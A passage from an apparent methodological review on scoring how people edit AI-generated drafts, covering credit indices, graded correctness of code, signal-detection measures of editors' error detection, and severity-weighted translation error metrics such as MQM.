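With these weights, R cannot fall below 0.55 if an editor replaces every word of a clip but leaves its timing, playback and voice alone, so the AI gets most of the credit for text it didn't write. If the editor instead deletes the clip and types the same new words into a fresh one, the AI gets no credit. Editors did both, and Do and colleagues found 11 insertions that merely reworded a clip the editor had deleted.

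Do and colleagues argue that edit distance alone gives too little credit for a repair such as changing "turn the paper 45 degrees" to 90. Their own formula may give it even less. If the instruction is a complete clip of 26 characters, the repair changes two of them, or about 8%. If meaning and style still score close to 1, R is about 0.98, and the editor gets credit for only about 2% of the clip.

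The index measures effort reasonably well. Across 112 edited drafts, the human share had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the time people took, compared with 0.68 for edit distance alone. These correlations are partly due to mixing good drafts with poor ones, and among the better drafts they were 0.59 and 0.53. Do and colleagues acknowledge that routinely deleting redundant clips can produce a large share, and that a small share can include careful repairs. They chose the weights by consulting experts, and nobody has yet tested the weights against blind viewers' ratings of the finished narration.

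### Graded correctness

Another approach is to grade the draft itself. Do and colleagues had a professional describer rate samples of the drafts on a scale from 0 to 5, which covers whether a description is true, useful, focused, polished and well timed. The scale is hierarchical, which presumably means that a description has to be true before its usefulness counts. This order makes sense for narration, because a polished description doesn't help a viewer if it is false. Most clips in the better drafts reached at least the level for usefulness, and an editor could correct them in place. In the poorer drafts, so many clips overlapped that the describer found grading each one impractical, and thought an editor would probably have to delete one entire draft and start again.

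Code is usually graded pass or fail. According to the review *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, studies most often measure whether a program works correctly, though one study also separated partly correct programs from incorrect ones. A pass/fail grade can miss differences between failing programs. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compares two programming tasks on which the model's programs scored zero because none passed every test, but the programs for one task passed a considerably larger share of their tests than the programs for the other.

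Partial credit can overstate how useful a draft is, though. *SecureCodeRL* (2026), which trains models to write code, gives a program 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without crashing and 0.6 if it also prints any output. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. This is reasonable for training, because partial rewards can move a model from producing nothing to producing something. But 0.6 is too high for a program that prints nonsense and fails every test when a person needs working code by a deadline.

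### Useful code that fails its tests

Dibia and colleagues asked programmers how useful faulty code is. They recruited 49 software engineers at a large technology company and analysed the ratings of 46. Each engineer judged 12 pieces of code that five AI models had written for problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. For each problem, the engineer saw the task, its tests, the AI's code and a correct solution by a human. They first judged whether the two programs did the same thing, without knowing which was the AI's. After learning which was the AI's, they rated how useful that code would be as a starting point and how much effort it would take to correct.

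Of the 213 pieces of code that failed their tests, 90 (42%) still got an average rating of at least "somewhat useful". Only 2 of the 77 that passed were rated lower than that. Adding a call that removed the minus sign from negative numbers fixed one failing function, which counted even and odd digits. Usefulness ratings correlated more strongly with low correction effort (r = 0.94) than with perceived accuracy (r = 0.87).

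This is good evidence that pass/fail grades undervalue some drafts, but the 42% doesn't estimate how often faulty code is useful in practice. Dibia and colleagues deliberately chose many problems on which test results and similarity to the correct solution conflicted. The models are also several years old, and the exercises are far shorter than most real programs.

A more serious limitation for the study of repair is that the engineers estimated the effort without repairing anything. They had a correct solution in front of them, so they could find the error by comparing the two programs. Lijo's cost model counts finding an error separately from repairing it, and these ratings mostly leave out the effort of finding it. A programmer without a correct solution might spend an hour looking for that minus sign, which would make the same code a poor starting point, or might never notice the problem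 and leave a residual error.

Dibia and colleagues also tested whether automatic scores could predict the engineers' ratings. Passing the tests correlated with usefulness at 0.61, and edit similarity to the correct solution at 0.48. A combined score did better, at 0.70:

$$\text{Combined}=\min(1,\ \text{Pass}+\text{Edit similarity})$$

Code that passes gets a score of 1, and code that fails gets partial credit for its similarity to the correct solution. Edit similarity counts the characters that a programmer would have to change, but it predicted how much effort a correction seemed to need less well than the pass/fail result did (0.48 against 0.62).

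A more recent paper, *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (2025), criticises labels such as "somewhat useful" as vague and grades code from 0 to 5 by the work it needs before release. A 5 means the code needs no work, and a 0 means that rewriting it is more efficient than repairing it. The scale resembles the choice between accepting, repairing and redoing a draft, but the grades don't strictly follow effort. A working program that needs major restructuring gets a 3, while a faulty one that needs a minor fix gets a 2.

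*QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) scores repairs by AI models and counts a repair only if the new program passes all its tests and the edit is no larger than a set multiple of the smallest edit that would have worked. With a multiple of two, the analyst's one-character correction to the rent sentence would pass. Her colleague's version would fail because the figure is still wrong, and a version with the right figure and 30 characters of padding would fail because the edit is too large. The size limit seems too strict for human editors, because extra changes can be improvements. The rule also gives no credit for repairing two errors out of three.

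### One edit, two verdicts

If rents had really risen by 3%, the analyst's change from 3 to 8 would have put an error into a correct sentence. Edit distance, semantic similarity and the retention score would be the same as for the repair, because none of them takes the true figure into account. They can measure roughly how much work the editor did and, with a baseline like Welzel and Vincent's, how much the draft influenced the finished text.

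Graded ratings reflect whether the draft is right, which makes them useful for choosing between AI models, but they describe the draft before anyone has edited it. Even combined with a similarity score, they don't show whether the editor changed the wrong figures or the correct ones.

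## Scoring repairs unit by unit with signal detection

To tell whether an editor changed the incorrect figures or the correct ones, a researcher needs to know whether each figure was correct in the draft and whether the editor changed it. Researchers can use signal detection theory to turn these records into two numbers. Sensitivity (d') measures how well the editor tells incorrect figures from correct ones, and the criterion (c) measures how ready the editor is to change any figure, correct or not.

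### Cutting a draft into units

For text, the idea of judging each claim separately comes from tests of factual accuracy. FActScore, a method from 2023, splits a chatbot's biography into statements of one fact each and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. For example, "She was born in Leeds in 1960 and trained as a nurse" becomes three claims. FActScore grades only the draft, so to score an editor as well, someone has to check whether the editor kept, changed or removed each claim.

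A researcher should split the draft into units before looking at anyone's edits, because the edits may otherwise influence how it is split. The researcher then labels each unit wrong or correct. This is easiest when the researcher knows where the errors are, as in *Beyond the Chat* (2023), where a chatbot alternated between accurate edits and deliberately false ones. Finally, the researcher compares the draft with the finished work and records which units the editor changed.

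That record needs a rule about what counts as a change. When the analyst's colleague expanded the sentence about rents, he changed most of it but left the wrong 3% in place. A wrong unit should therefore count as changed only if the edit alters the part that is wrong. For correct units, the researcher has to decide how much rewording counts as a needless change. A new comma hardly matters, but rewriting a whole sentence takes time and can introduce errors.

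Each unit then has one of four outcomes:

| | Editor changes it | Editor leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | Hit | Miss |
| Correct unit | False alarm (a needless change) | Correct rejection |

A miss is overreliance on a single unit, and a false alarm is underreliance. Keeping a correct unit is confusingly called a "correct rejection" because the editor rejects the suspicion that the unit is wrong. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong units the editor changes, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct units the editor changes.

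### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory assumes that every unit gives the editor some degree of doubt. Wrong units cause more doubt on average, but the two groups overlap, because a correct rent can look suspiciously high and a wrong one can look ordinary. In the standard version, doubt follows a bell curve in each group, both curves have the same width, and the editor changes every unit that causes more than a certain amount of doubt. Then

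$$d'=z(H)-z(F)\qquad\qquad c=-\tfrac12\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The distance between the peaks of the two curves is d'. If d' is zero, the editor changes wrong units no more often than correct ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the editor's cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means the editor is reluctant to make changes, and a negative c means the editor makes them readily.

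An editor who changes 84% of wrong units and 16% of correct ones has a d' of 2 and a c of 0. An editor who changes 50% of wrong units and 2.3% of correct ones also has a d' of 2, but a c of 1. Both are equally good at telling wrong units from correct ones, but the second needs stronger evidence of an error before changing a unit.

Accuracy alone can hide such differences. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of whether AI models call a tool, such as a search engine, when they should. Two models had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. Two editors with the same accuracy could differ in the same way and need opposite advice.

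Dong and colleagues also warn that criteria measured on different tests can't be compared, because the criterion depends on each test's mix of examples. A study that compares editors' values of c should therefore give them the same drafts. Habits unrelated to doubt also affect the criterion. For instance, some AI models have a bias toward answering "No", and an editor who likes to put every sentence into their own words will have a low c even if they suspect no errors.

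Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose the same framework for people who oversee AI in high-risk settings, where laws increasingly require human oversight. They argue that oversight is effective only if people reliably detect errors, and that features of the task, the system and the person can affect sensitivity, the readiness to report errors, or both. More time might help the analyst notice an old rent, for example, while fear of blame might only make her change more figures. The paper's argument is theoretical and is not tested in an experiment. It also extends the framework to unfair outputs, and points out that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Similarly, someone must choose a standard for the recommendation at the end of the rent brief before labelling it right or wrong.

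### Three editors and twenty units

Suppose three editors receive the same draft of 20 units, 4 of them wrong. Editor A changes three wrong units and one correct one. Editor B changes all four wrong units and eight correct ones. Editor C changes nothing.

The formulas don't work directly for B and C, because z is infinite for proportions of 0 and 1. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how language models tell AI texts from human ones, credits to a 1995 paper by Hautus. It adds half a unit to the hits and to the false alarms, and one unit to each total:

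$$H=\frac{\text{hits}+0.5}{\text{wrong units}+1}\qquad\qquad F=\frac{\text{false alarms}+0.5}{\text{correct units}+1}$$

| | Editor A | Editor B | Editor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong units changed (of 4) | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Correct units changed (of 16) | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| H | 3.5/5 = 0.70 | 4.5/5 = 0.90 | 0.5/5 = 0.10 |
| F | 1.5/17 = 0.088 | 8.5/17 = 0.50 | 0.5/17 = 0.029 |
| z(H) | 0.52 | 1.28 | −1.28 |
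| z(F) | −1.35 | 0.00 | −1.89 |
| d' | 1.88 | 1.28 | 0.61 |
| c | 0.41 | −0.64 | 1.59 |

If every repair succeeds and B's rewrites are all accurate, B produces the only error-free text. Whole-output scoring would pass B and fail A and C, although A left one error and C left four. A has the highest d'. B found every error but also changed half of the correct units, and someone who rewrites that much will catch many errors without recognising them.

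C's d' should be zero, since someone who changes nothing shows no ability to tell wrong units from correct ones. The 0.61 comes entirely from the correction, because the added half unit is a larger share of 4 wrong units than of 16 correct ones. Adding amounts in proportion to the sizes of the two groups avoids this. With 0.2 added to the hits, 0.8 to the false alarms and twice those amounts to the respective totals, C's two rates are equal and d' is zero. But the proportional correction also raises B's d' from 1.28 to 1.69, which shows how much any score based on four wrong units depends on the choice of correction.

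Researchers therefore have to pool several drafts for each editor. A's d' has a standard error of roughly 0.8, so A's lead over B on this draft could easily be due to chance. If A did equally well on ten such drafts, the standard error would fall to about 0.3 and d' would be 2.17. Pooling helps less with C, who would still have a d' of 0.49 after making no changes to ten drafts. For an editor like C, reporting the two rates without d' is better.

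Pooling ten drafts might also reverse the order of A and B. If B changed all 40 wrong units and 80 of the 160 correct ones, B's d' would rise to 2.25, slightly above A's. If B missed one of the 40, it would be 1.79. Four hits out of four on a single draft are too few to tell an editor who never misses an error from one who misses one in ten.

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) calculated each person's d' from only two judgements. Their 786 participants each guessed whether two teammates in an online chat were people or AI. Pooled over all 1,572 guesses, d' was 0.117, with a 95% confidence interval that just included zero. The average of the individual d' scores was also close to zero, but their standard deviation was 0.697. Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that participants were uniformly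 poor at the task, but two guesses per person are too few to establish that. They also applied the log-linear correction only to rates of 0 and 1. Doing the same in the editing example would raise A's d' to 2.21 and leave B's at 1.28, so it is fairer to correct every editor's rates.

### The best criterion

A high d' does not mean that an editor makes changes as readily as they should. The best criterion depends on how common errors are and what each mistake costs. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard formula, which for editing becomes

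$$\beta^*=\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{\text{cost of a needless change}}{\text{extra cost of a missed error}}\qquad\qquad c^*=\frac{\ln\beta^*}{d'}$$

Here p is the share of units that are wrong. A change is worthwhile when the level of doubt about a unit is more than β* times as likely to occur for a wrong unit as for a correct one. The second formula converts β* to the scale of c.

Suppose a needless change wastes 2 minutes and a missed error takes 60 minutes more than repairing it would have. One unit in five is wrong, so β* is 4 × 2/60, or 0.13. For an editor with A's sensitivity, the best criterion is then −1.07, while A's is 0.41, so A is far too reluctant to make changes. B is the better editor for this job despite the lower d', because B loses only 16 minutes compared with a perfect edit (eight needless changes), while A loses 62 (one missed error and one needless change).

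B comes out ahead only if a needless change wastes less than about 8.6 minutes on average. If one rewrite in ten turns a correct unit into a wrong one, that average rises from 2 minutes to 8, close to the break-even point. The total is then 68 minutes for A and 64 for B.

The best criterion is stricter when drafts contain fewer errors. If only one unit in fifty is wrong and everything else stays the same, the best criterion for A rises from −1.07 to 0.26. This is one reason a sensible editor may miss a larger share of errors when they are rare.

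The criterion, c, corresponds loosely to the reliance loss in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, and d' corresponds loosely to the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues' framework works without bell curves but requires a payoff for every outcome. A researcher can calculate d' and c from the edits alone and leave the payoffs to whoever uses the results.

An editor who doubts a figure can look it up before changing it. Looking up more figures raises d' but takes time, as in Lijo's model, so an editor with a low d' may have been careless or just short of time. Studies that compare d' between editors need to report how long each editor took.

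Choosing a criterion is harder when software helps the editor. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed factories, flight decks and power plants, where an automated monitor alerts a human operator who then decides what to do. They treated the person and the monitor as two detectors with partly correlated information, and found that the best alarm threshold for the monitor alone is not the best for the two together. A second AI system that flags doubtful figures in a draft has much the same role as the monitor. If its developer chooses the threshold that gives the highest accuracy in tests without a human editor, that threshold can be wrong for the person who has to deal with the flags.

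Douer and Meyer say the person should apply the same formula separately to flagged and unflagged cases. Suppose a checker flags three of the four wrong units and two of the sixteen correct ones. Of the flagged units, 60% are wrong, compared with about 7% of the others. With the original costs, A's best criterion is −2.03 for flagged units and −0.41 for the rest. A should therefore change nearly every flagged unit and remain fairly ready to change the others. This assumes that the checker and the editor make their mistakes independently. If the checker misses the same plausible-looking errors as the editor, the absence of a flag is much weaker evidence that a unit is correct.

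### Omissions, failed repairs and the size of a unit

Scoring unit by unit misses omissions, because an omission has no unit to change. If the rent brief leaves out the largest estate in the borough, splitting the brief into claims will not reveal this, and an editor who adds the estate gets no credit. FActScore has the same limitation. A researcher can list the required content in advance and count each missing item as a wrong unit, so that adding it is a hit. Needless additions are harder to score, because there is no limit to what an editor could add, so the false-alarm rate has no denominator. A simpler option is to leave omissions out of d' and report the share of missing items that the editor supplied, along with the number of needless additions. If the researcher created the omissions by deleting sentences from a complete draft, another option is to treat every gap between sentences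 as a unit that counts as wrong if a sentence was deleted there.

Detection is also only half of a repair. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), a study of audio description for videos, a draft mentioned chili sauce, a detail that came from the video's YouTube description and not from anything the editors could see. An edit that was meant to improve the narration then introduced a detail that nobody could verify. A researcher should therefore score detection with d' and c, and separately report the share of changed wrong units that ended up right. The number of residual errors among the original units is

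$$\text{residual errors}=\text{misses}+\text{failed repairs}+\text{correct units made wrong}$$

If one of A's three repairs fails, A's finished work has two errors instead of one, but A's d' stays at 1.88. If B introduces an error into one correct unit while rewriting, B's finished work has one error, and B's d' doesn't change either.

Asking people to mark suspected errors before they edit separates detection from repair more cleanly. *Correct Me If You Can* (2020) compared marking with rewriting for machine translations. Editors who rewrote changed some translations that were already accurate and fluent, while marking was less prone to this because it offered fewer ways to interfere with the text. Marking would also separate edits prompted by doubt from those prompted by a preference for different wording. But asking people to mark errors implies that there are errors to find, which may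 well lower their criterion, so the results may not describe how they edit at work.

Units in the same draft also depend on each other, so one discovery can produce five hits and one oversight can produce four misses. A researcher can merge units that share a cause, such as a rent and the percentages calculated from it, and count one hit or one miss for the whole group. When units are related in less obvious ways, the researcher should calculate the uncertainty from whole drafts. This treats ten drafts of 20 units as ten sets of related observations instead of 200 independent ones, which usually widens the confidence intervals. *Represented but misread* similarly calculates its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling groups of texts from the same source instead of single texts.

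The size of a unit can greatly change the score. Suppose A's 20 units are sentences in five paragraphs. Each of the first four paragraphs has one wrong sentence, and A's needless change is in the fifth.

| Unit | Wrong units changed | Correct units changed | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim (three per sentence) | 3 of 4 | 1 of 56 | 2.46 |
| Sentence | 3 of 4 | 1 of 16 | 1.88 |
| Paragraph | 3 of 4 | 1 of 1 | −0.15 |

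A looks like an excellent editor when the units are claims and a useless one when they are paragraphs, even though the edits are identical. Smaller units raise A's score mainly by adding correct material that nobody would have doubted, such as the name of the city. No unit size is naturally the right one, but a unit should at least be something that could plausibly be wrong by itself. Comparing editors on the same units also removes much of the problem, and reporting results at two unit sizes lets readers see whether the editors' ranking holds.

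Some units are neither fully right nor fully wrong, however finely one cuts. A sentence may give the right rent for the wrong kind of flat. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, allow for this by grading both the signal and the response from 0 to 1. If a unit is wrong to degree s and the editor changes it to degree r, then

$$\text{hit}=\min(s,r)\qquad \text{miss}=\max(s-r,0)$$

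$$\text{false alarm}=\max(r-s,0)\qquad \text{correct rejection}=\min(1-s,1-r)$$

The four values always add up to 1. For a sentence that is wrong to degree 0.6 and an edit of degree 0.4, the editor gets 0.4 of a hit, 0.2 of a miss and 0.4 of a correct rejection. This avoids forcing a half-wrong sentence into one category. But the values are only as good as the judges' agreement on what 0.6 means, and the degree of an edit would have to reflect how much the meaning changed instead of how many characters did.

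The assumption of equal bell curves is also a problem. Wrong units probably vary more than correct ones, because a draft can contain both an absurd total and a plausible figure from last year. If so, d' changes somewhat when an editor merely becomes more cautious. *Represented but misread* uses a measure that doesn't depend on where the cut-off lies, and this measure could be adapted to editing by having people rate how doubtful each unit seems. The area under the curve (AUC) is then the chance that a randomly chosen wrong unit gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen correct one, and d' is √2 × z(AUC), so an AUC of 0.90 gives a d' of 1.81. Ratings also provide more information per unit than a record of changes, so fewer drafts are needed.

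### Studies that come close

Few researchers have scored human edits to AI drafts this way, and no published study seems to report d' and c for them. Recent applications concern decisions about an entire output. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies both measures to people who make decisions with AI support, and notes that researchers have only recently highlighted signal detection as a way to model human oversight. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studies language models that accept or reject recommendations, some with planted errors. It tests whether an elaborate record of the steps behind a recommendation makes errors harder to catch, which would lower d', or changes how suspicious the overseer is, which would shift the criterion. It reports a shift in the criterion.

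The closest work on editing comes from translation, where people have corrected machine output for decades. In *Post-editing quality*, Koponen and Salmi (2017) had five students correct an English–Finnish machine translation, then judged whether each edit was correct and whether it was necessary. They judged most edits correct but 34% unnecessary. That figure is a share of the edits, whereas a false-alarm rate is the share of correct units that were changed, so calculating one also requires counting the correct units the students left alone. For editors A and B above, 25% and 67% of edits were unnecessary, while their false-alarm rates before the correction are 6% and 50%.

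*skLEP* (2025), a set of language tests in Slovak, comes closer to a full table. Annotators examined 60 machine translations, 30 of which a native speaker had selected for editing. They found that 16 of those 30 had needed no change and one of the other 30 had needed a capital letter.

Calculated directly from the table, the hit rate is 14/15 and the false-alarm rate is 16/45, which give an uncorrected d' of 1.87 and c of −0.57. But the sample contains equal numbers of selected and unselected translations, and the full set may not. If the native speaker had selected only 20% of all translations, the same findings would imply a d' of 1.93 and a c of 0.20. Sensitivity would hardly change, but the native speaker would be somewhat reluctant to make changes instead of very ready to. A study that samples units by whether someone edited them therefore has to weight the results by how common edits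 were.

Totals are easier to obtain than a record of each unit. *Beyond Human-Only* (2024) compared the number of errors before and after editing, because it is hard to tell automatically whether an editor corrected a particular error. But an editor who repairs five errors and adds two reduces the total by the same amount as one who repairs three and adds none. The study also found that people changed less in human translations than in machine translations, and suggested that errors in machine text may stand out more because its patterns are unfamiliar. That would be a difference in sensitivity. People would also make fewer changes to human translations if they trusted human translators more, and only a count of needless changes could separate the two explanations.

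*LangMark* (2025) does score decisions segment by segment, but the editors are AI models that correct machine translations. Models that made fewer edits, but were more often right that an edit was needed, produced better translations than models that caught more of the segments needing work. A segment counts as needing a change if a human editor changed it. If many of those human edits were as needless as the Finnish students', a model that rightly leaves a good sentence alone can be scored as missing a needed edit.

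## Weighting the remaining errors by severity

Hit rates and d' count every wrong unit equally, so an editor who overlooks a missing comma scores the same as one who overlooks an extra zero in a grant request. A plain count of residual errors has the same defect. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) describes a comparison by Ioannidis of a human interpreter with an AI translation system on English–Greek institutional speeches. The interpreter made 49 errors and the AI made 28, but most of the interpreter's errors were omissions, and the rates of major errors were closer, at 1.9 per 1,000 words for the interpreter and 1.4 for the AI.

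### How a weighted score works

Translators have a well-developed system for weighting errors by severity, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). It began in an EU-funded project and marked its tenth anniversary in 2024. A volunteer group, the MQM Council, maintains it. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) sets out the current version.

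An evaluator starts with a typology, a list of the kinds of error that count. MQM has seven broad categories, including accuracy, terminology and style, and users choose the more specific types they need. In MQM, "accuracy" means agreement with the source text, not with the facts. To score the housing analyst's rent brief, the evaluator would have to add a category for factual errors or treat the official rent table as the source.

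The evaluator then gives each error one of four severity levels, and each level has a default multiplier.

| Level | Multiplier | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | A matter of preference, or not the translator's fault |
| Minor | 1 | Limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is |
| Major | 5 | Serious effect on any of these, or an error in a highly visible or important place |
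| Critical | 25 | Makes the entire text unfit for its purpose, or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm |

Each type of error can have its own weight too. A legal client might count accuracy errors double, for example, while an advertiser might do the same for style. If n is the number of errors of type i at level j, s the multiplier for that level and t the weight for that type, the penalty is

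$$P=\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\,s_j\,t_i\qquad\qquad N=\frac{1000\,P}{\text{words}}$$

N is the penalty per 1,000 words, which allows comparison between texts of different lengths.

Suppose editors D and E each finish the same 500-word brief. D leaves one critical error, an extra zero in the grant request, and E leaves four minor ones, all missing commas. With every type weight set to 1, D gets 25 penalty points and E gets 4, which works out to 50 and 8 points per 1,000 words. In one of Lommel and colleagues' examples, the client accepts up to 10 points per 1,000 words. By that limit, D would fail and E would pass.

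The simplest MQM score subtracts the penalty per 100 words from 100. D gets 95.0 and E gets 99.2, which makes a brief with a disastrous error look nearly as good as one with a few missing commas. The MQM Council therefore added a calibrated score, which stretches the scale so that the highest acceptable penalty falls on a pass mark that people find natural:

$$\text{score}=100-N\times\frac{100-\text{pass mark}}{\text{acceptable penalty}}$$

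With a pass mark of 90, D gets 50 and E gets 92. Calibration makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change who passes.

### Different weights, different winners

Other schemes use different weights. The European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation multiplies minor errors by 50, major ones by 150 and critical ones by 1,500 when it marks contractors' work (*Evaluation of translation assignments*, 2024). *Framework for Translation Quality Metrics* (Prieto Ramos, 2023) uses a scale for legal translation from the LETRINT research project. It deducts 1 point for a minor error, 2 for a significant one, 3 for a major one and 5 for a critical one, which can also disqualify the text.

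| Weights | One critical error | One major error | Four minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors equal | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| MQM default | 25 | 5 | 4 |
| European Parliament | 1,500 | 150 | 200 |
| LETRINT | 5 | 3 | 4 |

E scores higher than D on all three published scales, but by only one point on LETRINT's. D scores higher whenever a critical error weighs less than four minor ones, as it does when all errors count equally. Prieto Ramos allows users to reduce his scale to three levels, with major as the highest. The extra zero would then presumably carry a 3-point penalty, and D would score higher.

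If D had left a major error instead of a critical one, the scales would disagree as published, with E scoring better under MQM's defaults and D scoring better under the other two. The levels don't correspond exactly, because LETRINT has an extra one between minor and major, but placing D's error there would only lower its penalty further.

The pass mark matters as well. E's four comma errors are acceptable under the example tolerance above, but they come to 8 points per 1,000 words on LETRINT's scale, a score Prieto Ramos classes as "poor" and unfit for publication.

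A paper that uses MQM may not use the default weights. *LQM* (2026) uses 1, 5 and 25, but *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) gives MQM's weights as 1, 5 and 10. An editor who leaves twelve minor errors does better than D under the first set and worse under the second. In the ratings behind *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026), only text that isn't a translation gets a 25-point penalty. The penalty is 5 points for other major errors and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. D would probably get 5 penalty points there and E 0.4.

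*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic scoring system with a much flatter scheme. The system grades errors from 1 to 4 by how far they distort the meaning and adds up the grades. D's one error at grade 4 would tie with E's four at grade 1. If E's errors were at grade 2, they would still count as minor, but E would score worse, with 8 points to D's 4.

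### Dividing by length

If D had left the same extra zero in a 5,000-word report, the penalty would fall to 5 points per 1,000 words and the report would pass, although the charity would still ask for ten times too much money. Many evaluation systems avoid this by failing any text with a critical error, whatever its total penalty, and the same rule is sensible for drafts.

One error can determine the score of a very short text. *LQM* divides the penalty by the number of words and sets the lowest possible score at zero. One critical error therefore gives any text of 25 words or fewer a score of zero, and a second cannot lower the score further.

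Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025), in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, object to dividing by length in direct proportion. One large client told them that a single major error is enough to fail a one-page translation, but that a seven-page translation should fail at three or four, not seven. When they asked quality managers at three organisations how many minor errors they would accept in texts of up to 20 pages, tolerance also grew more slowly than length. They propose a logarithmic limit for a text of x pages:

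$$E(x)=a\ln(1+bx)$$

If the client's limits are one major error in one page and 3.5 in seven, then a is about 2.1 and b about 0.6. The curve then allows five or six major errors in 20 pages, while the proportional rule allows 20. The managers answered from intuition, so the survey is evidence of what buyers tolerate, not of how much harm the errors do. A wrong rent does as much harm to someone who relies on it in a long brief as in a short one.

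### Harm and noticeability

W3C's *MQM Terminology* defines severity as an error's effect on how usable the text is, which is roughly a measure of harm. Other researchers use the word for how easy an error is to notice. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning, and tested how many of them 12 AI reviewers would find. They used three severity levels: subtle, clear and blatant. A subtle numerical error is a mismatch in the second decimal place between the abstract and the body, and a blatant one is a set of percentages that add up to more than 100%.

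Most of the AI reviewers found more errors at higher grades. That would make sense if the grades measure how noticeable an error is, but harmful errors aren't necessarily easy to find. Noticeability and harm sometimes overlap, since a citation that reverses a paper's conclusion is both easier to notice and more misleading than one that slightly misquotes a value. Zubeldia and colleagues warn that they matched the grades within each type of error but not between types, so a subtle citation error may be harder to find than a subtle numerical one.

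LETRINT's scale is partly the reverse of the peer-review benchmark's, which puts a typo in its lowest grade because it is subtle. For LETRINT, Prieto Ramos describes a minor error as one that is obvious and doesn't affect the content, such as a verb that doesn't agree with its subject.

A rent brief can contain any combination of the two.

| | Easy to notice | Hard to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm | The same word twice in a row | A rent that is wrong by £1 |
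| Great harm | A grant request for £40 million from a small charity | Last year's rent in the calculation of the grant |

Suppose a draft contains last year's rent, which would take up 600 minutes of the charity's time later, and percentages that add up to 130%, which the director would notice immediately and fix in ten minutes. A researcher who measures harm by how noticeable an error is might give the percentages 25 points and the rent 1. An editor who repairs only the percentages would then get a smaller penalty than one who repairs only the rent (1 point rather than 25), despite leaving the charity with 600 minutes of trouble instead of ten.

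The confusion can also spoil an experiment. If all the harmful errors are easy to notice, people will catch more of them even if they ignore the stakes. To test whether people check more carefully where errors matter more, researchers need to plant all four kinds of error listed in the table.

In Lijo's cost model, harm is the later cost of a missed error (c), and noticeability determines the time needed to find an error (κ). In signal detection theory, more noticeable errors raise d', and more harmful ones lower the best criterion.

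### The cost of repair as severity

Severity can also mean the work that a repair takes. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, applied MQM's multipliers to machine translations of scientific abstracts and to human-corrected versions of them. They define a critical error as one that makes the content completely false or unusable, so that it must be totally rewritten. The extra zero in D's brief meets the first part of this definition but not the second, because one keystroke would repair it.

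*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (Wang, Lua and colleagues, 2025), a newsroom study, rated the severity of issues only by how much reshooting they required. Five journalism students spent 14 weeks turning written news stories into short TikTok videos. An AI tool suggested characters and drafted scripts, and the students reported editing about half of the text before performing and filming it. An editor reviewed the first finished version of each of the 26 videos. She classed an issue as major if the student had to reshoot the entire video, and as minor if reshooting part of it was enough.

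The editor traced 11 of the 15 major issues and 15 of the 19 minor ones to the AI tool. The students had accepted all 26, filmed them and spoken the lines aloud, so they can hardly have missed them by skimming. Two professional television journalists did little better in a smaller study of six videos, where four of the six major issues and five of the eight minor ones came from the AI. One of them kept a meaningless phrase about training "railings" because they assumed it was a real expression.

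This is useful evidence that people accept poor AI content in work they care about, but it doesn't show that the AI made more mistakes than the students did. The tool was the source of 76% of the issues, but the students used it for 77% of the videos (20 of 26). Wang and colleagues didn't count the AI errors that the students repaired before filming, so one can't calculate a hit rate. They didn't count needless changes either.

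The origin assigned to an issue depended partly on how origin was defined. When the AI drafted a script and a student edited it, the editor still attributed any remaining incorrect information to the AI. She belonged to the research team, which had set up the newsroom for the study, and no second editor checked her judgements.

Many of the issues were also matters of taste. The most common major issue was an overly positive or promotional tone, which accounted for four of the AI's 11 major issues. Because the severity levels depended on reshooting, a video being too long counted as a major issue, while a false statement in one line of dialogue would probably have counted as minor.

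### Whether raters agree

A severity-weighted score depends heavily on who assigns the levels. If another evaluator rated D's extra zero as major instead of critical, the penalty would fall from 50 points per 1,000 words to 10, and D would barely pass.

Lommel and colleagues report that linguists often disagree about the extent, type and severity of an error, and that trained evaluators agree better on large samples than on single sentences. They attribute this to ambiguity in language, not to a fault in the evaluators. They may be right, but that doesn't help a researcher decide how serious a particular error in a brief is. They also cite earlier work showing that a stable quality rating takes more than 200 sentences, far more than one brief usually contains. So even if an evaluator can mark every error in D's brief, that one brief is a poor basis for rating D as an editor.

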